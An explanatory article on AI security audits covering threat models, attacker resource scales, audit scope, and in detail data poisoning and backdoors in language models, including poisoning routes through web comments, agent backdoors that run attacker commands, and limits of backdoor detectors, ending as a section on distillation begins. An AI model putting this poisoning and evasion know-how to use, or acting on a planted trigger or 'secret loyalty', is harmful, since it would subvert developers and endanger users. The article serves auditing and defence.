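# Attack capabilities that an AI security audit must cover

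## What an AI security audit covers and how it describes an attacker

An AI security audit is an independent check of whether an AI system and the company that develops it can withstand deliberate attack. The auditor measures both against a published standard or a claim the company has made about itself. Part of the work is ordinary computer security, since AI companies, like other businesses, have to protect laptops and passwords and guard against unhappy employees. The rest has less precedent because a model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. An attacker can sometimes exploit those patterns without breaking into anything.

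The value of an AI security audit depends largely on two choices the auditor makes early, the audit scope and the threat model. The scope sets which assets, attackers and attacks to examine. The threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know, what access they have and what they can spend. Two auditors could examine the same company and correctly reach opposite conclusions if one assumed the attacker was a bored amateur and the other assumed a foreign intelligence service.

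### What makes a check an audit

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, uses it to cover exploratory evaluations and monitoring as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it more strictly. It separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into a training run), from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and it uses "assessment" for either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. For frontier developers, whose models are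 at most a year behind the state of the art, the paper also calls for the auditor to be independent and to have deep access to non-public information.

An AI security audit covers much more than a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, for example by counting its correct answers to multiple-choice questions or testing whether it can find flaws in software. A capability evaluation need not involve an attacker. A high score on a hacking test suggests that the model would be useful to a criminal, but does not show whether a criminal could get the model to help.

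In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to make the system fail, for example by getting a chatbot to produce something it should refuse. Brundage and colleagues note that the results depend on the testers' skill, so an exercise that finds nothing may reflect a strong system or a weak team. In a penetration test, which comes from ordinary computer security, hired testers try to break into a company's systems by looking for unexpected failures and chaining small weaknesses together. The two overlap in practice, but penetration testers mostly target networks, accounts and servers, while AI red teams mostly target the model's behaviour.

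Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Capability evaluations, red-team exercises and penetration tests are mostly ways of collecting evidence. Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can copy a model's weights out of the company. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it without its owner. A capability evaluation would not test this claim, but penetration testers could take an ordinary employee's account and try to get the weights out. If they fail, the auditor still has to find out whether the servers they attacked are the ones that hold the model, whether other copies exist, whether the access logs show anyone doing what the claim rules out, and whether staff describe the same procedure as the policy documents. The auditor can judge the claim, and state how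 confident they are in that judgement, only after these checks.

Brundage and colleagues concluded that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they count a few early reviews as audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Neither companies nor evaluators typically published substantive threat models. For anyone using the results, the missing threat models are arguably a worse problem than the limited access, because readers cannot tell what a pass means without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind.

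### Where an attacker can reach a model

Different organisations often handle a large language model's data collection, training, deployment and application development, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An auditor hired by one of these organisations may not be able to see what the others did.

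Data collection is open to the widest set of attackers. Developers gather text and images from many public websites, and anyone who can publish on one of those sites has some chance of getting material into the training set. In data poisoning, an attacker plants such material to make the trained model behave as they want. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy a few of the listed domains and change what later downloaders collect, without accessing the developer's own systems.

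Developers next train the model on the bulk data, then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, often using ratings from human contributors. An attacker might be one of those contributors, or might tamper with the training code or the open-source libraries it relies on, or publish a doctored model for other developers to build on. Such a model can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers have found backdoors that survive when another developer fine-tunes the model for a new purpose.

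Once training ends, the weights are files in storage, and a developer usually has more of these files than outsiders expect. Brundage and colleagues list multiple checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and custom weights stored in a customer's own data centre. An attacker who can read any of these files can steal a model, and one who can write to them may be able to alter it. At this stage, attackers mostly use the old methods of intrusion and bribery.

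After deployment, anyone with an account can send inputs, which is enough to attempt a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid), recovery of pieces of the training data, or model extraction (copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it). Other attackers use the material that the model reads. Developers connect models to documents, databases and search results, and a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Someone who can edit a web page that the model will read can therefore add instructions that the model may follow. This is prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for some inputs from users themselves. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which a database runs a piece of user text as a command.

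An agent is a system in which a model works through a task by repeatedly choosing a tool, running it, and reading the result. Each result is a new input that an attacker may have influenced, and the model's outputs are now actions, such as terminal commands. A hijacked agent can therefore do more harm than a hijacked chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it can use whatever permissions its user gave it.

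These stages do not always happen in order. Some systems keep learning from their users after release, which gives every user a little influence over training. Microsoft released a chatbot of this kind, Tay, on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within about a day because users had poisoned it.

### Writing down the attacker

The life cycle shows an auditor where attacks can enter, but a threat model also has to describe the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, which classify or score things, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. They then sort attacks along four axes: the stage at which the attack occurs and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

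The taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative systems. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people getting timely use of the system, for instance by sending inputs that use up computing power. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's ends while its users go on trusting it. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information. "Privacy" is used broadly here and covers a company's secret weights as well as the medical records in a training set. In misuse enablement, a goal added specifically for generative systems, the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

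Access means the parts of the system an attacker can reach. These may include some of the training data, the model itself (through downloadable weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune), the documents the model will read while running, or only the box where users type queries. Query access also varies, since a service that returns the probability of each word along with the text gives an attacker more information than one that returns only text.

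Black-box attackers know little or nothing about how the system works, while white-box attackers know everything about it, including the training data and the design. Grey-box attackers are in between; they might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Few outsiders have perfect knowledge, but testing against one shows how the system holds up in the worst case. The white-box definition also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence in place. Testing with these attacks can show the company whether a defence works only while nobody knows about it.

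A threat model that treats an attacker's access and knowledge as the same thing can understate the risk. For example, a company that offers its model only through an API (an application programming interface, which lets other software send queries to a hosted model) might describe every outside attacker as black-box. But an attacker can develop an attack on a different model, one whose internals are free to download, and then try it on the closed model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks do transfer in this way. Such an attacker has only query access to the target but full knowledge of a similar model.

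The four axes don't cover an attacker's money, staff or patience, and the paper deliberately makes no recommendation on how much risk an organisation should accept. An auditor still needs to assume some limit on the attacker's resources, because very few systems would pass against an attacker with an unlimited budget.

### How much the attacker can spend

In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, ranks attacking operations in five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, from amateurs up to the highest-priority operations of leading state programmes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts opportunistic criminals after money near the bottom of the range. OC3, the middle category, includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. An OC5 operation has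 roughly a thousand specialists working on it for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

The scale combines funding, expertise, headcount, infrastructure and existing access into a single number, and each category has all the capacities of those below it. An auditor can therefore say "secure against OC3" and others will know roughly what that means. RAND used the scale to estimate which attackers could carry out each of 38 ways of getting at a model's weights.

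RAND based those estimates on expert judgement from workshops and interviews with 32 specialists, who agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. There are reasons to think the estimates understate what the most capable attackers can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Pricing an attack is also misleading when the attacker is a state, because an intelligence service that already has the tools and footholds pays only the small extra cost of using them again.

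The estimates also refer to a single operation, but an attacker can repeat attacks that take few resources many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2% and 50 attempts, the chance is about 64%. Real attempts on the same defence are rarely independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but more attempts still raise the chance of success. A threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets as well as how capable the attacker is.

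The scale fits insiders badly, because a disgruntled engineer may have no money or team yet start with access that an outside group would need months to gain. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five categories to the theft of research know-how. Its participants rated human intelligence threats (recruiting or exploiting people) as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including OC1. If they are right, an attacker's budget is a poor predictor of whether this route will work, and the threat model has to specify insider access separately.

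### Two example threat models

A threat model that covers the NIST axes and the attacker's resources fits in a few lines. The two illustrative examples below could both apply to the same company.

| | Fraudster with an API key | State service with an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Misuse: obtain scam messages that the safeguards should block | Steal the weights of an unreleased model |
| Stage | Deployment | Storage, possibly training |
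| Access | Queries through a paid account | An employee's working credentials, plus whatever the service can reach from outside |
| Knowledge | Black-box for the target, white-box for open models used as practice | Grey-box to white-box: internal documents, where the copies are, which alarms exist |
| Resources | Around OC1 or OC2; many cheap attempts | OC4 or OC5; few attempts, long preparation |
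| Evidence to collect | Jailbreak tests by skilled testers; records of how fast staff notice and close abusive accounts | An inventory of every copy of the weights; access logs; staff interviews; trial thefts using staff credentials |

The entries in the bottom row barely overlap. A company could pay for months of jailbreak testing and learn nothing about whether its engineers could steal the model. Good control of staff access likewise does little against the fraudster, who never comes near the storage servers. But RAND's categories are cumulative, so the state service can do everything the fraudster can, including opening an account and sending queries. An auditor who accepts the state service as a realistic attacker is therefore also accepting the fraudster's methods as realistic.

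Small changes to either model would change the auditor's work. If the insider means to plant a backdoor instead of stealing anything, the goal becomes an integrity violation, and the auditor has to check who can write to the weights or the training data as well as who can read them. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign intelligence service working in secret. A company faces a considerably harder problem if its own government is willing to use its domestic legal and physical powers against it.

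### Where the scope ends

Published accounts of AI security disagree about which kinds of attacker to cover. Fraudsters and spies, for example, require such different work that an auditor may want to leave one of them to someone else.

One way to set an audit's scope is by attack technique. In *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) catalogues twelve types of attack. They interfere with a model's training or with inference (the running of a trained model), or they exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. AISI Japan leaves out the theft of a model's weights through a flaw in a network device, because such a theft does none of these things and the institute assumes that the company is defending itself against conventional attacks anyway. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity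 taxonomies.

It is sensible for a catalogue to leave network security to the good guidance that already exists. But the resulting boundary is odd, because AISI Japan includes stealing a model through a machine's physical memory and excludes stealing the same model over a network, a difference the model's owner is unlikely to care about. An auditor who used the catalogue as a checklist, which is not its purpose, could pass a company even if an attacker could steal its weights through an unpatched router.

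Stein and colleagues divide the work in almost the opposite way. They distinguish governance, security and model audits, and define a security audit by the systems that prevent unauthorised access to, and use of, a lab's technology and data. This includes cybersecurity, physical security and information security, so a security audit would consider both a lab's routers and the risk that an engineer is bribed. They place adversarial testing of the model, including jailbreaks, under model audits, although "unauthorised use" could be read to cover jailbreaks. They split the work this way because security audits are fairly mature in other industries, so private firms under public oversight can do them, whereas the more sensitive model tests need rare skills and, in their view, the direct involvement of a public body.

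That arrangement can miss attacks that involve agents. For example, a prompt injection in an email might lead an agent to hand over a password, which the attacker then uses to enter the company's network. The attack starts within the model auditor's scope and ends within the security auditor's, so both could work carefully and still miss it.

Brundage and colleagues want the scope to follow the company. They name four categories of risk that auditing of frontier developers should cover:

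- intentional misuse, where malicious people use the system for things like cyberattacks or fraud;
- unintended system behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting files that its user needed;
- information security, including theft of weights, leaks of user data and sabotage of models;
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

An AI security audit is narrower than this because it concerns deliberate attack. It covers all of information security and misuse, as well as unintended behaviour that an attacker can provoke. It excludes most of the social harms because they have no attacker.

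Their main argument for looking at the whole company is that an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The auditor may test the well-guarded flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with broader permissions. The company may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the auditor's findings no longer describe the system in use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still assist with them once a developer has built it into an agent. Or the public API may be well defended while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and bypass the API's defences. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

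One objection to examining a whole company is that it takes at least months, needs several kinds of specialist, and requires the company to show outsiders what it most wants to keep secret. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say that individual audits may concentrate on particular areas, provided that the auditors frame their conclusions in relation to the whole company and that the audits together cover every area.

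That seems about right, and it settles most of the dispute. A narrow audit is fine if the auditor defines it by what the company could lose, states which routes to that loss nobody has examined, and names who is responsible for those routes. Limiting the audit by attack technique alone is riskier, because attackers can combine techniques.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

"Misuse" can refer to attacks on an AI system or attacks carried out with one. In an attack on an AI system, someone poisons its data, steals its weights, or gets it to ignore its safeguards. In an attack with AI, the system is a tool and the victim is usually somebody else, such as a pensioner who receives a fraudster's message. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, mostly concerns attacks on AI systems. It classifies ways of getting round a model's restrictions without specifying what harm the attacker goes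 on to do. The misuse category of Brundage and colleagues covers that harm.

A jailbreak connects the two, because the fraudster has to attack the model before using it to attack anyone else. Attackers can also use AI against the AI company, to write the email that tricks an employee or to look for the flaw in the router. RAND estimated how feasible attacks were in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some might change substantially over time. A threat model that still equates an attacker's capability with the number of people it employs may therefore be out of date.

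An auditor who leaves out either side gets numbers that are hard to interpret. Suppose 3% of jailbreak attempts succeed. That may be tolerable if the model writes mediocre scam emails, but probably not if it can find exploitable flaws in widely used software. Only a capability evaluation will show which kind of model the company has built. An auditor who studies only misuse can make an equally serious mistake by giving a company full credit for safeguards that stop working once someone else runs the model.

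## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker can change a model without accessing the company's computers by getting enough of the right pages into its training data, and ordinary tests may not reveal the change.

### How planted text changes a model

A language model starts training with random weights. For each stretch of text in the training data, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't check who wrote a document or why, so a page planted by an attacker affects the weights in the same way as any other page.

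Most false claims planted in training data, such as that Paris is in Spain, would have little effect because far more documents contradict them. An attacker who wants a backdoor can avoid this by choosing a trigger that hardly ever occurs in honest text and pairing it with the behaviour they want in every planted document. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the pairing. This is probably much of the reason that backdoors need so little data, though the details are still partly guesswork.

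The attacker's task is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write D for the clean data, P for the planted documents, k for the largest number of documents the attacker can plant, and θ for the weights. L measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The attacker wants to

choose P, with at most k documents, to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D and P together).

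The developer looks for the weights that best predict all the training data, including the poison. The attacker chooses the poison before training so that those weights also serve the attacker's objective. That objective usually has to reward normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, since a company is unlikely to release a visibly broken model.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) expresses the developer's half of the problem as a weighted average. If a share ε of the examples is poison, training minimises (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poison. When ε is tiny, the poison has little weight in the total, so an attacker might seem to need a sizeable share of the data.

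Nobody can solve the whole problem exactly for a large model, because testing each guess at P would take another training run, and an outside attacker doesn't know D. In the experiments below, the researchers wrote poison using a fairly simple recipe and checked whether it worked, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

### Sabotage and subversion

The behavior that A rewards depends on the attacker's goal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes model sabotage from model subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run, while subversion makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests.

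Banerjee and Aarne rank subversion by sophistication, from systematic political bias to basic backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme on the attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a trigger. They think today's models can't do this but future ones may. The more sophisticated kinds are also harder to detect. A sabotaged model does badly on benchmarks, and evaluators can expose a biased one by asking it enough political questions, but a backdoored model can pass any test that leaves out the trigger.

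Attackers can pursue some of these aims against older and simpler systems too. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on training examples, say from "harmless" to "malicious", to shift a classifier's boundary between the two. This usually just makes the classifier less accurate, but researchers have also planted triggers by changing only the labels.

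### Where the poison goes in

Pretraining data comes mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs to be or recruit an employee or contractor to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than web data because they expect attacks to come from outside.

Poisoning through user feedback is an exception to the rule about insiders, because it requires no access to internal systems. If a company trains on its users' ratings, a group of users could prompt the model to give bad answers and give each one a thumbs up, gradually shifting its behaviour.

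Unlike poisoning training data, poisoning retrieval data doesn't change the model's weights, because the model looks up these documents while answering. If the operator deletes the bad document, the effect should stop, whereas a developer who finds poison in the pretraining data may have to retrain the model.

| Poisoned material | Who can usually reach it | Are the weights affected? | What an auditor can check |
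|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Yes | Sources, collection dates, filters |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors, suppliers | Yes | Who wrote, changed and approved each batch |
| Feedback data | Paid raters, sometimes ordinary users | Yes, at the next round of training | How much influence one account or group can have |
| Retrieval data | Anyone who can edit the documents the system looks up | No | Editing rights and history |

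A company that builds on somebody else's model may have no access to the records for any of these rows.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), which reported what was then the largest pretraining poisoning experiment. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for making good use of a computing budget, so the largest model trained on over 20 times more text than the smallest.

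The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training.

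The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, or one token in roughly 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share more than 20 times as large, and the attack worked about as well on both models.

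If the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250, an amateur in the lowest of RAND's five categories could write them, and a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to put them. An attacker who instead needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. That figure would rise with every larger training run, so the biggest developers would be the safest.

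The pattern also held in smaller tests. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also used fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

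*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poisoning's effect. In runs with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, models ended up answering over 70% of triggered prompts in German. The result depended heavily on the kind of clean data. The clean examples were sequences of numbers, and when the researchers replaced all of them with general instruction data, the rate was 0%. Dilution is therefore not a reliable defence, though these results don't show that clean data generally makes poisoning worse.

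### Getting the documents into the training data

Anthropic argues in its account of the 250-document study that the attacker's main problem is getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that one page was included could always make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put a number on this for comments left on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments with planted text in their own copies and ran these through the software that developers use to extract and filter web text. About 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the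 three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wants 250 pages in the final data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. They also ruled out programmatic adverts as a route, because text in those adverts never made it into the extracted pages.

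I̶t is tempting to combine the two studies and say that 190,000 spam comments will buy a backdoor.

Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as the documents in the 250-document study. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

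Still, planted text sometimes ends up in training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. By their account, users could then get past the model's safeguards.

### What later experiments changed

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, that they tested nothing above 13 billion parameters, and that they did not put their pretraining backdoors through realistic safety training. In their language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is possible but goes well beyond the evidence.

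Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic attack, a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put the models through clean post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant or agent. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any run issued the command.

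The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was an ordinary string that could turn up in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in text the agent reads, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of clean models.

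With the same budget, writing the poisoned documents in a different way cut the 92.7% to 3.2%. Choosing the wording is part of the attacker's outer optimisation problem, so a failed attack that used only one recipe is weak evidence that poisoning cannot succeed.

However, 0.1% of this corpus is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the same training seed at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents hold about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. So 250 documents seem to be enough for one easy backdoor, but more harmful ones probably need more. The low-dose figure comes from a single training run, though, and Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective ordinary string at that dose.

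It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison once post-training is over. Hu and colleagues found that they are. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of poison, which biased models towards one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning, their smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning tends to disturb a general preference but rarely affects a behaviour that needs a trigger. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier systems.

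The share of training data that is poisoned does seem to matter for general damage to a model. Halder and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of corrupted tokens, and compared how well they predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. All else equal, a fixed number of bad documents therefore does less damage as the corpus grows.

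The measured values of the exponent a are somewhat puzzling because they are not whole numbers. If training responds smoothly to a little poison, the weights shift in proportion to ε. The clean model is already at the point of lowest error, where a small shift makes almost no difference, so the damage should grow with ε². Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are responsible, because a training process that keeps more of the useful rare data is also more influenced by the poison. They prove this for a simplified model and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models.

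This suggests that auditors should worry more about subversion than sabotage when the attacker is an outsider posting on the web, because sabotaging a large model probably takes far more text and ordinary benchmarks have a decent chance of catching it.

### What records can and can't show

Provenance records show where each batch of data came from, when the developer collected it and which filters it passed. They can also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can use these records to confirm that the developer trained on the data it vetted. Smith and Ingram recommend the same kind of check for downloaded models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for each saved version of a model, in case an intruder swaps in a poisoned one.

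A page that was poisoned before the developer collected it will still have a valid hash. Reading a sample of the data won't help much either. Suppose the 260-billion-token corpus consists of 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of coming across even one of the poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3 million.

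Software can filter every document, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Hu and colleagues point out that their poison reads as ordinary prose, and that because an attack needs so few poisoned documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data in which a language model acting as the filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe backdoors that a model acquires by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Full access to the training data is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor.

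Access logs are more useful for fine-tuning and feedback data, because fewer people have access to it. An auditor can compare the people who changed each dataset with the people who had permission to, and look for changes that nobody reviewed. With the company's agreement, adding harmless marked records through an ordinary contractor's account would also be a useful test of whether anyone notices. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a more ambitious version, in which security companies try to poison frontier models as part of government-led exercises. These methods don't address poisoning by outsiders who leave comments on other people's websites.

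### Why passing every test proves little

An auditor who can't find the poison in the data can look for its effects in the model's behaviour, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens. A clever search might still find the right one, for example by noticing that part of a trigger has a slight effect.

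*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient search can find some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the model decides on them as it would without the backdoor. The firm can then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that encodes a valid signature and guarantees approval.

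Without the key, the bank could find such an application only by forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. Even if it had both the honest model and the backdoored one, the bank could not find an input on which they disagree. Further training on the bank's own data would not reliably remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors of this type can survive it.

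The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model and can build anything into it, that the signature scheme is secure, and that the tester has only black-box access. A tester who could inspect the model's internals might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help the tester find the backdoor, but only for certain simple models, such as a network with a single hidden layer of random features. In that version, the attacker runs the correct training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

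So the theorem is mainly about a dishonest trainer, and it doesn't show that someone posting on the web could do the same. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data would fall short of their stronger standard. But the result matters to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, or whose own engineers could rewrite the training code. One remedy is for the trainer to prove that the training ran as agreed, with random numbers that someone else supplied or checked. This would take considerably more computing than the training itself.

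Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that defenders can recover the trigger rule of a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses attached to them. The defender needs white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If a training procedure can install the rule from one set of such examples, it can also learn the rule from a similar set, so the defender can recover the rule by rerunning the procedure. In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

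However, the defender needs examples of the trigger in action. A company investigating a known incident may have them, but an auditor examining an apparently normal model usually won't. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule but does not cover discovering that a backdoor exists.

### How well the detectors work

The best-known recent scanner comes from Microsoft. It relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training data, which means that text sampled freely from a model may contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

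That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. A clean scan is still useful evidence if the backdoor resembles the ones in the test. The scanner missed 5 of 41, or 12%, so a clean scan would lower an auditor's estimate of the chance of such a backdoor from, say, 5% to roughly 0.6%.

The scanner may not work on backdoors unlike the ones in its test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely sampled texts had anything to do with it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests of another scanner, BAIT, on collections in which about half the models had backdoors, many of them with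 random sentences as triggers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed a newer kind of trigger.

Auditors with white-box access can look for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it recovered 0 of 16 against an adaptive attack. The second result deserves much more weight if the threat model includes a capable attacker.

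Other researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports probes with an AUROC above 99% on models deliberately backdoored for study. This means that a probe almost always gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to a harmless one. But such a probe detects the misbehaviour only as the trigger sets it off, so it will find nothing if the auditor never supplies the trigger.

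Probes may therefore be more useful after release, when the attacker supplies the trigger. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, limiting its permissions, and asking a person to confirm risky actions, since nobody can guarantee clean data. An auditor can test these controls by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model, triggering it in an isolated environment, and recording whether the controls stop the resulting command. This test doesn't require finding any hidden trigger.

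## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

An attacker can copy a model's abilities by sending it a large number of questions, saving the answers and training another model on them. This is a distillation attack, the form of model extraction that AI companies complained about most in 2026. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model or break into the company that owns it. They use the same service as paying customers, so the company has to work out which of its customers are copying the model.

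### From query to trained copy

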